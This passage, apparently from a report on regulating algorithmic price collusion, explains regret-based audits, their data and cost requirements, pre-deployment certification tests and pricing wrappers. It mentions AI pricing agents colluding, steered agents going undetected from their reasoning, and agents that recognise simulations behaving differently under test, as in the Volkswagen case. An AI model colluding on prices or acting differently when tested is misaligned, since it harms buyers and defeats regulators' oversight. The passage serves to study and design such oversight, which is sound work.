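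Platforms may not want to use these rules. When sellers collude, the simpler rule reduces their total revenue, which also reduces the income of a platform that takes a percentage of it. Many platforms also sell prominent positions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated shopping agents that strongly favour products at the top of a list. Sellers' attempts to exploit this helped buyers when the platform ranked products by quality, but did great harm when it ranked them by bids. Auctioneers can use a simpler tool, the reserve price.

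### Auditing a seller's prices

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that does not require access to the agent's code or reasoning. It asks whether the seller's prices were close to the most profitable ones, given the demand it faced and the prices its rivals charged. The audit measures the shortfall as regret:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{p}\max_{p'}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\left[\pi_t(p')-\pi_t(p)\right]$$

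For each price $p$ that the seller used, the formula finds the single replacement $p'$ that would have earned the most in the same periods. It then averages the gains over all $T$ periods.

If both sellers in the logit market charge 1.81 in every period, each earns 32.8 per period. A seller whose rival charges 1.81 would earn the most, 36.8, by charging about 1.62. Its regret from staying at 1.81 is therefore about 3.9 per period, or 12% of profit. Regret is zero when both sellers charge the competitive price.

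The calculation takes the rival's prices as given, so a firm cannot defend its high price by arguing that a cut would have started a price war. The audit catches enforced collusion and most agents that price high by default. An agent that charges too little also fails, even though buyers benefit. Hartline and colleagues accept that some sellers will fail the audit because they price poorly, since good pricing algorithms are readily available.

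Checking each price separately matters when a seller has private information. In one example, a seller with a cost of 0.10 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all buyers would have earned it more, so a simpler audit that checks only for this would pass it. But whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned about 8% more by charging 0.60.

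The main difficulty in an audit is finding out what other prices would have earned. Hartline and colleagues have the seller draw its prices at random from recorded probabilities that give every price at least a small chance. If the seller charges 1.60 in one period out of 50, the audit weights that period's sales by 50. The method does not suit most language-model agents, which return one price, but some of Bichler and colleagues' agents already gave probabilities for 21 prices.

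*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price. Its audit instead assumes, pessimistically, that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried nothing lower, the audit assumes that everyone would have bought. Even a competitive seller therefore has to experiment with other prices to pass. An agent that charged exactly the competitive price in every period would fail, because the audit would assume that a lower price, such as 1.46, would have sold to all 100 buyers.

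The method also needs a lot of data. With ten possible prices, each charged at least 5% of the time, and a regret limit of a tenth of the highest price, the 95% guarantee requires about 73 million periods. A seller that changed its price every second would need more than two years to collect that much. This is a worst-case bound and less data may be enough in practice, but the method suits busy online markets better than shops that set prices daily.

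A regulator also needs to know the seller's costs. In the example above, charging 1.81 would be the best response if each unit cost 1.39 instead of 1.00. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learners that priced above the competitive level. With the true cost of 0.10, one seller's estimated regret was 0.012, twice an example limit of 0.006. With an assumed cost of 0.30, the estimate was 0.003, and the seller would have passed the audit. They suggest investigating costs in each market, which makes the audit more expensive.

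### Certifying agents before use

Certification would test agents before they set any prices. Hartline and colleagues list possible requirements, including an inspection of the code, a formal proof that the algorithm cannot collude, and a standard set of tests. Inspecting the code that runs a language model reveals little about how it will set prices, and nobody has a practical way to prove that such an agent will not collude, so tests are the realistic option. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* supports certification and reports that a language model could not detect steered agents from their reasoning, which is a good reason to test their prices instead.

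A useful test would force price cuts to detect punishment, and vary the currency scale to detect defaults based on round numbers. It would also include several kinds of rival, since GPT-4 agents reached the competitive output against simple programs but not against each other. The certificate would have to cover the model, instructions and data, and would lapse whenever the firm changed any of them.

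Hartline and colleagues doubt that testing agents in advance can be enough, because no regulator can try every situation an agent will meet. A firm could also cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests. A language-model agent that recognises a simulation, as Claude models often did in the vending-machine experiments, might behave differently in a test even if its owner didn't intend it to.

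Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner propose requiring sellers to attach a "pricing wrapper" to their algorithms, a monitoring program that keeps regret low. This could work with an opaque language model because the wrapper does not have to interpret the model's reasoning. However, it would need to check each price separately. Hartline and colleagues prove that if regret is measured only against the best single price, one seller can lead a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm to high prices while both meet the standard.
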